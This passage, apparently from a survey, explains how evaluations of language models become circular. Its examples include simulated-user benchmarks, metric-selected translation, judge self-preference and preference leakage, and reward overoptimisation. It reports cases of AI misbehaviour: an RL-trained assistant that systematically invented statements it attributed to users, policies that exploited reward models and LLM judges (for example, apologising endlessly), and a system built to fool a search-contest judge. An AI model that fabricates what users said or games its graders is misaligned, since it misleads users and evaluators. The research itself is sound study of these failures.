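Here z records the conversation so far. The model works with the 15 most relevant attributes of a task, so z has 28 entries, two for each of the other 14 attributes. One entry shows whether the assistant has asked about the attribute, and the other holds the user's answer. The weights β<sub>c</sub> come from the complete profiles of other users. Because those profiles are limited in number, the weights remain uncertain, with a mean μ<sub>c</sub> and a covariance matrix Σ<sub>c</sub>. For a new user, the prediction is

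$$v_c \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_c^\top z,\; z^\top \Sigma_c z + \sigma^2\big)$$

Each answer changes z, and with it the predictions for attributes that the assistant has not asked about.

CAPE also uses the belief model to choose the next question. Under the *information gain* rule, it picks the attribute whose answer should most reduce the total uncertainty about the others:

$$I(c) = \sum_{c' \neq c} \Big( \mathrm{Var}[v_{c'} \mid H] - \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathrm{Var}[v_{c'} \mid H, (c, v)] \Big)$$

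H stands for the answers so far, and the expectation is over the user's possible answers, according to the model's predictions. A simpler rule is to ask about the attribute with the most uncertain prediction. Each rule also has a version that picks questions at random but favours the better ones. Bose and colleagues used validation data to choose among these four options for each question set.

In one example, one user rates their liking for a conversational tone as 5 and another rates it as 1. CAPE then asks the first user about humour and the second about formal definitions. After five questions, it passes its prediction of the user's whole profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

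The main competing method is Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Bose and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning to ask questions, with the PrefAlign score of the final response as the only reward. This makes learning hard, because the score comes only after all five questions and doesn't show which of them helped. With 20 attributes, there are 1,860,480 ways to choose five questions in order. CAPE avoids this problem because its training profiles label each preference separately.

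A second rival, the *population average*, asks nothing. It gives GPT-4.1 the average preferences of users and lets it write the response from those.

### Percentages of oracle and points on the scale

Bose and colleagues report their main results as a percentage of oracle, which they calculate in the same way as PrefDisco's normalised score:

| Question set | Population average | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
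|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| AIME | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| SocialIQA | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Mean | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

CAPE leads reinforcement learning by 12 percentage points on average. The population average, which uses no information about the individual user, leads reinforcement learning by 7. So more than half of CAPE's advantage requires no questions, and the five questions and the inference from them add about 5 points.

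The choice of questions matters even less. In an appendix, the judge's raw scores after five questions range from 4.31 to 4.44 on the five-point scale. Within each question set, the four adaptive rules differ by at most 0.04, and choosing questions at random scores only 0.01 below the best of them. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated trials. Bose and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mostly from what CAPE infers from the answers. An ablation supports this, because without the learned correlations, performance stays close to the population average however many questions the assistant asks.

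CAPE's leads look much smaller on the judge's scale. If the gap between a generic answer and the oracle were 1.24 points, as it was for Lan, CAPE's 12-point lead over reinforcement learning would be about 0.15 points, and its lead over the population average would be about 0.07. Differences this small could still matter to people, but an experiment with simulated users can't show whether anyone would notice them.

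Bose and colleagues also measured *adaptivity*, which is how often the next question changes when two users answer the current one differently. The rate was 39 to 62 percent for CAPE and 0 to 28 percent for the reinforcement-learning model. Adaptivity is a good diagnostic measure because it needs no judge and directly tests whether the method responds to the user, but it is a poor guide to benefit. CollabLLM, a model other researchers trained to be generally interactive, changed its next question 28 to 75 percent of the time but reached only 20 to 26 percent of oracle. The reinforcement-learning model achieved its best alignment on AIME, where it asked every user the same questions.

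### The same list at every stage

The shared assumption enters before CAPE's first question, when a language model writes the profiles. PrefDisco's prompt instructs that model to keep a person's preferences consistent with those it gave the same person on earlier problems, especially preferences about tone. Some of the correlations that CAPE exploits may therefore result from this instruction. Others reflect the preferences that three language models associate with a florist or a surveyor. Real people's preferences surely correlate too, but the experiment doesn't show how strongly, or whether the pattern is the same.

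The simulated users answer from the same profiles. If the assistant asks about something that isn't listed, they are prompted to say they have no strong preference and not to make one up. They may answer briefly if the question relates to their background, but using that answer doesn't raise the assistant's score. "Do you need to decide tonight whether to go to hospital?" could be the most useful question an assistant asks a patient in the conversation, but in this test it would probably waste one of the five turns.

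The oracle also depends on the list. It is given every attribute in the profile, so a score of 100 percent of oracle means that a response is as good as one written from the complete list. If the list omits what the patient most needs, the oracle's response can omit it too and still count as 100 percent.

Finally, the judge grades only the listed attributes, weighted by the profile, and nobody assesses the response as a whole. Lan's oracle answer greets her in Vietnamese, compares the students to flowers in a bouquet and calls the algebra a "Flower Shop Calculation". It earned full marks for analogies, narrative and real-world connection. A floral designer might enjoy this answer or find it patronising, but Lan is fictional, so there is no real reaction to compare with the score.

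The gap is clearest in the example that Bose and colleagues use to motivate their work. Two people ask what to do about a headache. Ibuprofen would suit the first, a marathon runner who wants fast relief. The second is pregnant and should avoid it, but she doesn't know that she should, so she can't state it as a preference. The assistant has to find out that she is pregnant. But according to its developers, PrefDisco covers preferences about communication, not content. A high score on it is evidence that CAPE can discover how the woman likes things explained, which is a different skill from discovering that she is pregnant.

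PrefDisco includes a correctness check that might have covered part of this gap, but Bose and colleagues report only alignment, the number of questions needed and adaptivity. Their results therefore don't show whether CAPE's answers to medical questions were right.

### What the comparison establishes

The reinforcement-learning baseline trained directly on the score, which baselines in circular evaluations usually don't do. CAPE's belief model learned from the profiles behind the score and never used the score as a reward. GPT-4.1 wrote and graded the final responses for every method, so any bias toward its own writing should largely cancel out.

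The result is therefore strong evidence that, if what people want consists of separate attributes with correlated values, learning those correlations from complete profiles predicts a new user's profile better than reinforcement learning from one final score. CAPE does this with about 10,000 parameters, so the reinforcement learning method's worse result was not due to a lack of capacity.

However, the condition favours CAPE. Its belief model has the same structure as the users it predicts, and it needs complete profiles to learn from. These are easy to produce for invented users, but somebody would have to ask each real user about every attribute, and people may not have a settled answer to a question like "For Storytelling Approach, what is your preference on a scale of 1-5?"

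Reinforcement learning depends less on the list of attributes, because a model that learns from one final number could use any number, including a real user's overall rating of the response. CAPE's belief model could not learn from such a rating, because the rating isn't broken down by attribute. A test based on overall ratings could therefore shrink CAPE's lead, and might even reverse it.

### The case for decomposed scores

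PrefDisco gives a diagnostic reason for scoring attributes separately, but there are other good reasons. For Bose and colleagues, the main benefit is that a method can learn from each attribute directly, and CAPE's results support this, at least for simulated users.

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* that outside annotators can't see a user's true preferences, so even careful human ratings may miss what that user wants. They also object that LLM judges tend to produce coarse overall scores that are hard to verify, and argue that explicit criteria let others check each part of the judgment.

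Both objections are fair, but they concern judgements by someone other than the user. A user who judges a response as a whole doesn't have to guess at their own preferences. The user may still be wrong about whether a medical answer is correct, which is a reason to check accuracy as well.

Qiu and colleagues also draw the list from a better source, texts that a real person has written. Their method, PARL, proposes candidate criteria and keeps those that the person's past texts satisfy. In the strictest setting, every past text must satisfy a criterion for it to be kept. Reinforcement learning then trains the model that writes the criteria, rewarding it when the person's real response to a new task scores higher than imitations by other personalised systems.

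This ties the rubric to evidence about a real person, which an invented profile can't provide. It suits a writing assistant that has to sound like its user. It suits the medical assistant less well, because how patients write is weak evidence of what they need to read. The strict filter also removes preferences that depend on the situation, such as wanting detail about a diagnosis but brevity in an emergency. PrefDisco's profiles include such preferences by design.

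### What people checked

Bose and colleagues follow PrefDisco's procedures for criteria, simulated users and judging, and describe them as backed by extensive human evaluation. The annotation study in PrefDisco's appendix supports a much narrower claim. Three computer science graduate students judged two problems from each of the ten question sets. For each problem, they said whether each of 20 attributes was relevant for personalising a response. An algorithm had marked half of those attributes as relevant.

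The annotators' agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, any two annotators would have given the same label about 73 percent of the time. The developers reasonably call this moderate and acceptable for a subjective task.

They also report that annotators matched the majority vote 61.5 percent of the time on average. That can't be right if the majority vote came from the same three people. When three people answer yes or no, at least two are always in the majority, so the average can't fall below 66.7 percent. Either the annotators were compared with something else or the figure is a mistake.

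Even perfect agreement in this study would show only that the attributes are relevant to the problems. The annotators did not grade responses, so the study has no human grades to compare with the judge's. They also did not answer the assistant's questions in place of the simulated user or say whether the weights were sensible. They judged relevance in general, as outsiders, and did not say what they themselves wanted.

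The PrefDisco paper acknowledges that simulated users may not capture how real people express preferences, and that it did not study excessive personalisation or assistants that put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. Bose and colleagues expect real preferences to be noisy, inconsistent and changeable, and recommend letting users correct what the system has inferred about them. These cautions are sensible, but they mostly assume that real preferences fit the same list of attributes, only with more noise. Tests with real users could also show that the list itself is wrong.

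### A simulated user who plays along

An appendix to the CAPE paper describes what can go wrong when a simulated user is too agreeable. Bose and colleagues trained a variant of the reinforcement-learning model to converse in ordinary language. The variant had the list of possible attributes, and its simulated users were cooperative, adding a sentence or two to each answer. The main comparison used passive users and did not include this variant.

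In the example, the user is a stringed-instrument maker from Kraków with a question about a child's psychiatric diagnosis. He wants the symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns, and he wants to go through the material at his own pace. The assistant begins by telling him that he mentioned a preference for "social learning energy", which he did not. It then claims that he also mentioned familiarity with the diagnostic process, a liking for auditory repetition, a preference for collaborative problem solving and knowledge of complications from blood transfusions.

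The simulated user never objected when the assistant attributed invented statements to him, though a real person would probably have asked what it was talking about. Four of his five replies were some version of "no strong preference" or "whatever you think is best", and the assistant never discovered either of the things he wanted. Bose and colleagues found that the model invented users' statements systematically, and that the problem was hidden during training because the simulator went along with it. The reward depended only on how well the final response matched the profile, so it did not directly penalize the inventions.

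## Selecting data or outputs with a relative of the judge

CAPE's profiles, simulated users and score all came from one benchmark. Developers who notice such an overlap often keep the method and switch to a different metric or judge for the final test. This removes less of the inflation than one might expect, because metrics and judges trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The clearest measurements come from machine translation, where researchers routinely pay professional translators to mark errors and can compare those marks with automatic scores.

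### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A translation model assigns a probability to each possible translation of a sentence. The simplest way to get an output is *greedy decoding*, which takes the most probable next word at every step. But the most probable translation is often not the best one, so researchers also use *minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding*, in which an automatic metric makes the choice:

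1. The model samples a set H of candidate translations.
2. The metric u(h, y) scores each candidate h as if another candidate y were a correct human translation.
3. The system averages each candidate's scores and keeps the candidate with the highest average.

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{y \in H} u(h, y)$$

Suppose the metric scores three candidates in pairs, giving 0.8 to A and B, 0.7 to A and C, and 0.4 to B and C. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, A averages 0.75, B 0.60 and C 0.55, so the system returns A. The other candidates stand in for the missing human translation. A related method, *quality estimation decoding*, scores each candidate separately with a metric that needs no reference translation and keeps the best, which is a form of best-of-N selection.

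Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) found in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* that MBR decoding could produce real improvements. They drew 1,000 candidates per sentence and selected among them with BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Professional translators then marked errors, counting 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. For English to German, the average error score fell from 2.03 with a conventional search for a probable translation to 1.57 with BLEURT. BLEU, an older metric based on the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference, fell from 34.3 to 29.2, so a developer relying on it would have rejected the improvement.

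### Gains that professional raters did not find

Three years later, most of the benefit of selecting with a single metric had disappeared. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 candidates per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many metrics. Raters then marked errors in the translations of 400 text segments for each of six language pairs.

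The table shows some of the results. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL are neural metrics, MetricX-QE is a version of MetricX that needs no reference, and chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference. Lower is better for MetricX and the human error score, and higher is better for XCOMET-XXL and chrF.

| Selection method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | chrF | Human error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
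| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 1.52 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 | 1.59 |
| Best candidate by MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 1.77 |
| MetricX-QE filter, then MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.6 | 50.7 | 1.53 |
| Ensemble of varied metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 1.27 |

Selecting with MetricX cut MetricX's own error estimate by 58 percent, but the raters found slightly more errors than in the greedy translations. The XCOMET-XXL score, which wasn't used in this selection, still improved by 3.2 points. It improved by 2.9 points for the ensemble, which the raters did find better. The supposedly independent metric therefore failed to distinguish the selection that raters preferred from the one they didn't. The automatic scores average 14 language pairs and the human scores only six of them, but that is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

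MetricX-QE is an even clearer example, because raters judged the translations it selected worse than the greedy ones, although six other neural metrics scored its selections higher. chrF fell, but that isn't a reliable warning, since BLEU, which also measures overlap with a reference, fell in the 2021 experiment when the translations improved. A metric whose errors are very different from those of the neural metrics can avoid their shared bias and still be wrong.

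In one Chinese test sentence, a seller has not shipped an item yet but can do so in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL selected a translation saying that the seller didn't have the item in stock. Both metrics scored this fluent mistake above the greedy translation, while two other neural metrics scored it lower. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding favours such mistakes when many candidates share them, because a metric like MetricX compares the candidates with one another without using the source sentence. Across all languages, selecting with MetricX reduced errors of style, terminology and local convention but increased errors of accuracy. Modern models already write fluently, so there was less to gain from the metric's strengths.

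The ensemble had each metric rank all 128 candidates and chose the candidate with the best average rank. It lowered the human error score from 1.52 to 1.27, a statistically significant improvement. Combining MetricX with its close relative MetricX-QE brought no improvement over greedy decoding, so variety seems to matter more than the number of metrics, as the earlier calculation with correlated errors would predict. Only one person rated each translation, but the same person rated every version of a given sentence, which makes the comparison fairer.

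### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this problem *metric interference*, where developers use the same or related metrics to both tune and evaluate a system. They distinguish direct interference, where the metric selects the outputs, from indirect interference, where it influences the model's training.

The experiment on indirect interference compared four versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, each trained on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample, and the other three used the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX. On English to Chinese, each filtered model ranked first on the metric used to select its data. Filtering also beat random sampling on most metrics, so it probably did help. But the scores couldn't show which filter was best, and the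 experiment had no human ratings to settle the question.

Direct interference caused greater distortion. Pombal and colleagues used COMET, another neural metric, to select among 20 candidates from a translation model with 7 billion parameters. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. They then compared this change, sentence by sentence, with the effect of upgrading to a 70-billion-parameter model without metric selection. After the upgrade, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70 percent of sentences. After selection with COMET, about a third of sentences improved on COMET but got worse on chrF.

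Selection also changed what a given COMET score meant. A sentence whose chrF stayed the same gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Without interference, a difference of that size between systems would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 percent of the time. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in a similar but weaker way. The same pattern appeared in human ratings of English to Chinese translations from WMT24, an annual translation contest, where a system that selected with COMET had scores too high for the quality that people saw. Automatic metrics ranked that system first in all 11 language pairs of the contest, but the human raters did not.

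Pombal and colleagues' remedy, MintAdjust, estimates what COMET would have said without interference:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a regression model, in this case a random forest, to predict each COMET score from the other metrics' scores.
3. For the system that did use COMET, replace its COMET scores with the model's predictions.

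This requires no human ratings, but scores on the other metrics are also inflated if those metrics share COMET's errors. Using many metrics should dilute the effect.

The correction helped only a little. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each metric's ranking of the systems, and the confidence in that ranking, agreed with human ratings, with 1 as perfect agreement. MintAdjust scored 0.8278, against 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. It beat COMET in seven of the 11 language pairs and tied in two, but a large loss on English to Ukrainian cancelled almost all of the gains. Among the strongest systems, it scored 0.685 against COMET's 0.678. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the unaffected systems reached 0.866, but the researchers chose that combination after trying several on the same test data, so the figure is probably too high.

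XCOMET and MetricX, the usual replacements for COMET, scored slightly below it, at 0.820 and 0.822. These scores measure only whether a metric ranks systems correctly, and a metric can do that while greatly overstating the winner's lead.

### Preference leakage

LLM judges have the same problem. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with Prometheus 2, a language model trained for judging, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET's fell. More often, developers use one model to write training data for another, called the student. Li and colleagues define *preference leakage* as inflation of the student's score because the judge is related to the model that wrote the data.

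In their main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate student model on each set of answers, starting from a base model without instruction training to limit the influence of other models. They then compared the students in pairs on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, with the three original models as judges.

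Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The *preference leakage score* for models i and j is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where A<sub>i</sub> is the average of the win rates that the two judges give to the student of i, and A<sub>j</sub> is the same for the student of j. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 62 percent and the rival student 38 percent, both averages are 50 percent and the score is 12/50, or 24 percent. Because both judges see the same answers, a student's real quality does not create a high score. The judges have to disagree about it.

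For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on Qwen 2.5 14B gave similar results. The near-zero score shows that GPT-4o and Llama agreed, but both could have been biased. Llama would therefore have been nearly useless as a check on GPT-4o's judgments of these students, even though the two models come from different companies.

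Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data:

| Relationship between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, the new student learned from an intermediate model and never saw the judge's own answers, yet most of the bias survived. A developer who buys or downloads training data may have no way to find out about such a connection. Diluting the data with human-written examples or answers from other models reduced the leakage roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which it vanished.

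The score also depends on how the student is trained. When GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of existing answers, and the student trained on their choices, the score was 5.2 percent. This suggests that most of the leakage comes from imitating the judge's writing. Consistent with this, rewriting the answers to neutralise their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and neutralising their format cut it to 9.8 percent. Deliberate favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because the judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers.

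These scores measure disagreement between judges, so they can't show which judge is closer to what people want. To test that, Li and colleagues used human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other answer. Paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce this gap, which was then 18.7 points, even though removing style had made judges agree more in the previous test. Adjusting the verdicts using a separate held-out set worked best and reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

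### Separating self-preference from real quality

A judge from another provider cannot favour its own outputs. How much this helps depends on the strength of *self-preference*, the tendency of a judge to rate its own answers too highly. Self-preference is easy to overestimate because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with verifiable answers and found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge had itself failed the task. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for quality by subtracting a more trusted "gold" judgement from the score a judge gives its own response.

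Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, made a similar correction with human ratings. Three people rated each of 5,364 responses from nine models, and the same models also acted as judges. In simplified form, their regression is

$$\text{judge's score} = a_j + b_j \cdot \text{human score} + \gamma_j \cdot [\text{own}] + \lambda \cdot [\text{same family}] + \text{error}$$

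The terms a<sub>j</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> account for a judge that is generally lenient or insensitive to quality. γ<sub>j</sub> then measures how many extra points the judge gives its own responses, and λ measures how many it gives its relatives' responses.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured responses from related models, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias was only about 0.02, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so it could change which model ranked first. The human ratings were noisy, so the estimate of bias may include some real differences in quality.

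In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that even corrected measurements exaggerate self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model and measured how often the judge voted for it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline.

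This is reassuring for comparisons between methods, because a judge that accepts wrong answers from all models alike doesn't favour any one method. But results vary widely around the average. Qwen 2.5 72B's preference for its own wrong answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, exceeded the baseline by 19.3 percentage points, though on only 50 examples. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 22.8 points less than those of other models. The matching rule also requires only that the replacement be equally wrong, so some replacements may come from the judge's relatives. If the judge favours those too, comparison with the baseline understates the bias.

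Clear criteria do not eliminate self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs by the rate for unrelated models' failed outputs. A judge that passes 6 percent of its own failed outputs and 4 percent of the others' would have a ratio of 1.5.

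On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20. The ratio can be this large when errors are rare, and 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. GPT-5's failures might also have been harder to spot. But when the researchers grouped problems by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was still 7 to 15 in three of the four groups. In a simpler test of instruction-following, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant self-preference.

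On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other judges did, after allowing for its general leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11 extra points, while the larger Llama judge gave itself none. The panel served as the standard because no human ratings were available. Self-preference was especially likely on criteria about communication and emergency referrals. For the medical assistant, these would cover its reassuring tone and its advice about going to hospital.

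In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections rather than generated text, in which style and quality are hard to separate. When the judges did not know who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding authorship is therefore an easy precaution. The result is also consistent with the idea that much of the remaining bias in ordinary tests comes from the style of the text, which hiding a name does not remove.

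### What a judge from another provider leaves in place

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured how much bias switching to a judge from another family would remove. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare one another's answers to 194 prompts, and no judge saw its own answers. The Yi judge favored its own family, giving Yi's answers 49.7 percent support when the other three judges gave them only 42.1 percent on average. Checking whether the Yi judge supported its own family more than other families didn't reveal this bias, because Yi's answers were weaker.

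Judges from all four families favored their own family's answers more than other judges did on the same answers, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not shrink this advantage. By comparison, a leakage score of 23.6 percent means that two judges' win rates for the same student differ by about 24 points, if the students are evenly matched. The comparison is rough because the experiments treat ties differently, but it suggests that training on a judge's answers creates much more bias than belonging to the same family.

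Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to the judge, which assigned each token about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this predictability, the family effect shrank by 61 percent. They don't claim that predictability causes the bias, but if it does, a judge from another company will also favour a method whose writing it can easily predict.

Other experiments support this concern. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like them, including models from other families, even after controlling for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way this happens. A judge marks another model's wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. As a result, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves,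 especially related models, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Dietz and colleagues recommend reserving one model family for evaluation, but they warn that overlapping training data may preserve the bias.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

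$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that using judges from different model families did not by itself make their errors independent when they all used the same prompt.

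Panels still have some value. In the rubric experiments, a majority vote of judges from five model families was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The judges' quality contributed more to this than the variety of families. Switching providers or adding judges is a sensible way to reduce favouritism toward one model or family, but it can't rule out a preference that all the judges share and users don't.

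### When the judge becomes a component

A judge that agrees well with people today may not do so later, because developers may build it into the systems it scores. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes this problem for search systems and systems that write answers from retrieved documents. Researchers validate a judge by checking that it agrees with human assessors about a set of existing systems. Developers then find that they can improve their own systems by using the judge inside them, for example to reorder results or filter training data. The judge now has to score systems unlike those used to validate it, so the old agreement figure no longer applies.

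The improvements can be real, as they were with Umbrela, and competition makes developers more tempted to seek them. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) points out that if only LLM tools measure performance, developers have a strong incentive to build those tools into their systems.

Dietz gives four conditions for trusting an LLM judge:

- **Independence:** the judge and the system do not share a model family, prompts or training signals.
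- **Decomposition:** the judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall score.
- **Human material:** the evaluation relies on something that a language model can't guess from the query, such as a list of essential facts compiled by people.
- **Repeated human checks:** each round of evaluation compares the judge with new human judgements of current systems.

Decomposition makes mistakes easier to find, but the coding results show that a judge can favour its own outputs even on narrow, objective questions. Repeated human checks are the strongest safeguard because they test the judge on the systems it is grading.

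Dietz is pessimistic about purely automatic safeguards. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that a system can use anything an evaluator can use. If the evaluator adopts a panel of judges, developers can optimise for the panel. Developers can also train on existing human judgements, but not on future ones.

At least one system has exploited a known judge. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that a system built to fool the judge was entered in the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation contest at TREC, an annual series of search evaluations. It came 5th under automatic scoring and 28th when people assessed the results. This deliberate attempt doesn't show how quickly ordinary systems drift toward a judge's preferences, and *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that few empirical studies have examined this circularity in search.

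## Training against a reward model or rubric and then grading with it

Selecting with a metric, as in the translation experiments, can only return outputs that the model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the *policy*) answers a prompt several times. A judge or reward model scores each answer, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. After hundreds of updates, the policy may write answers that it would almost never have produced at the start and that nobody checked the judge on.

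Repeatable errors do the most damage here. Later updates tend to cancel the mistake when a judge overrates one answer by chance, but if it overrates every answer with some feature, each update adds more of that feature. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy kept apologising, its reward rose, and the training run collapsed. Answers that exploit a judge's errors can look normal. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning easily exploited LLM judges of school mathematics, which accepted ordinary wrong solutions.

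In *overoptimisation*, or *reward hacking*, the proxy score that a policy trains on keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Researchers can't detect this from the proxy score, so they need a *gold score*, a more trusted measure to check it against.

### Three ways to expose the gap

Human judgement is the most direct gold score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on labellers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained several policies against it, varying the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' actual preference fell increasingly far below the reward model's prediction, until the two were negatively correlated.

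Length may have been part of the problem, because even a later version of the reward model favoured longer text. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 percent of the time.

Because people make the final comparison, this design guards against errors that only a model would make. But the labellers were trained to apply the researchers' definition of a good summary, both when they supplied training data and when they judged the results. If that definition omitted something readers care about, neither the reward model nor the gold score would measure it.

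Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also tried a cheaper check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and graded it with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training and then diverged, with the second model's scores lower.

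This guards against overfitting to the particular comparisons in the training half. But both halves came from the same crowdworkers, and most of the answers came from models of one size, so the two reward models could easily have the same blind spots, as Bai and colleagues warn. A gap between the scores is good evidence of overoptimisation, but finding no gap is weak evidence against it. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy directly, they found real improvement, but their ratings did not match the reward models' predictions.

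In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges entirely with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Because the gold score required no human judgements, they could measure it often enough to plot it as a smooth curve.

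Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The gold score for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning followed

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly overoptimisation reduces that rate. In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 responses, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

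Independent random error, as in the best-of-16 example, would slow the gold score's rise but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the policy moving away from the responses the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

This design guards against noise and measures exactly how far the proxy departs from the gold model. But the proxy learned from the gold model's labels, so any mistake in the gold model counts as truth. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment leaves out the gap between the labels and what people intend.

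### More data and fresher data

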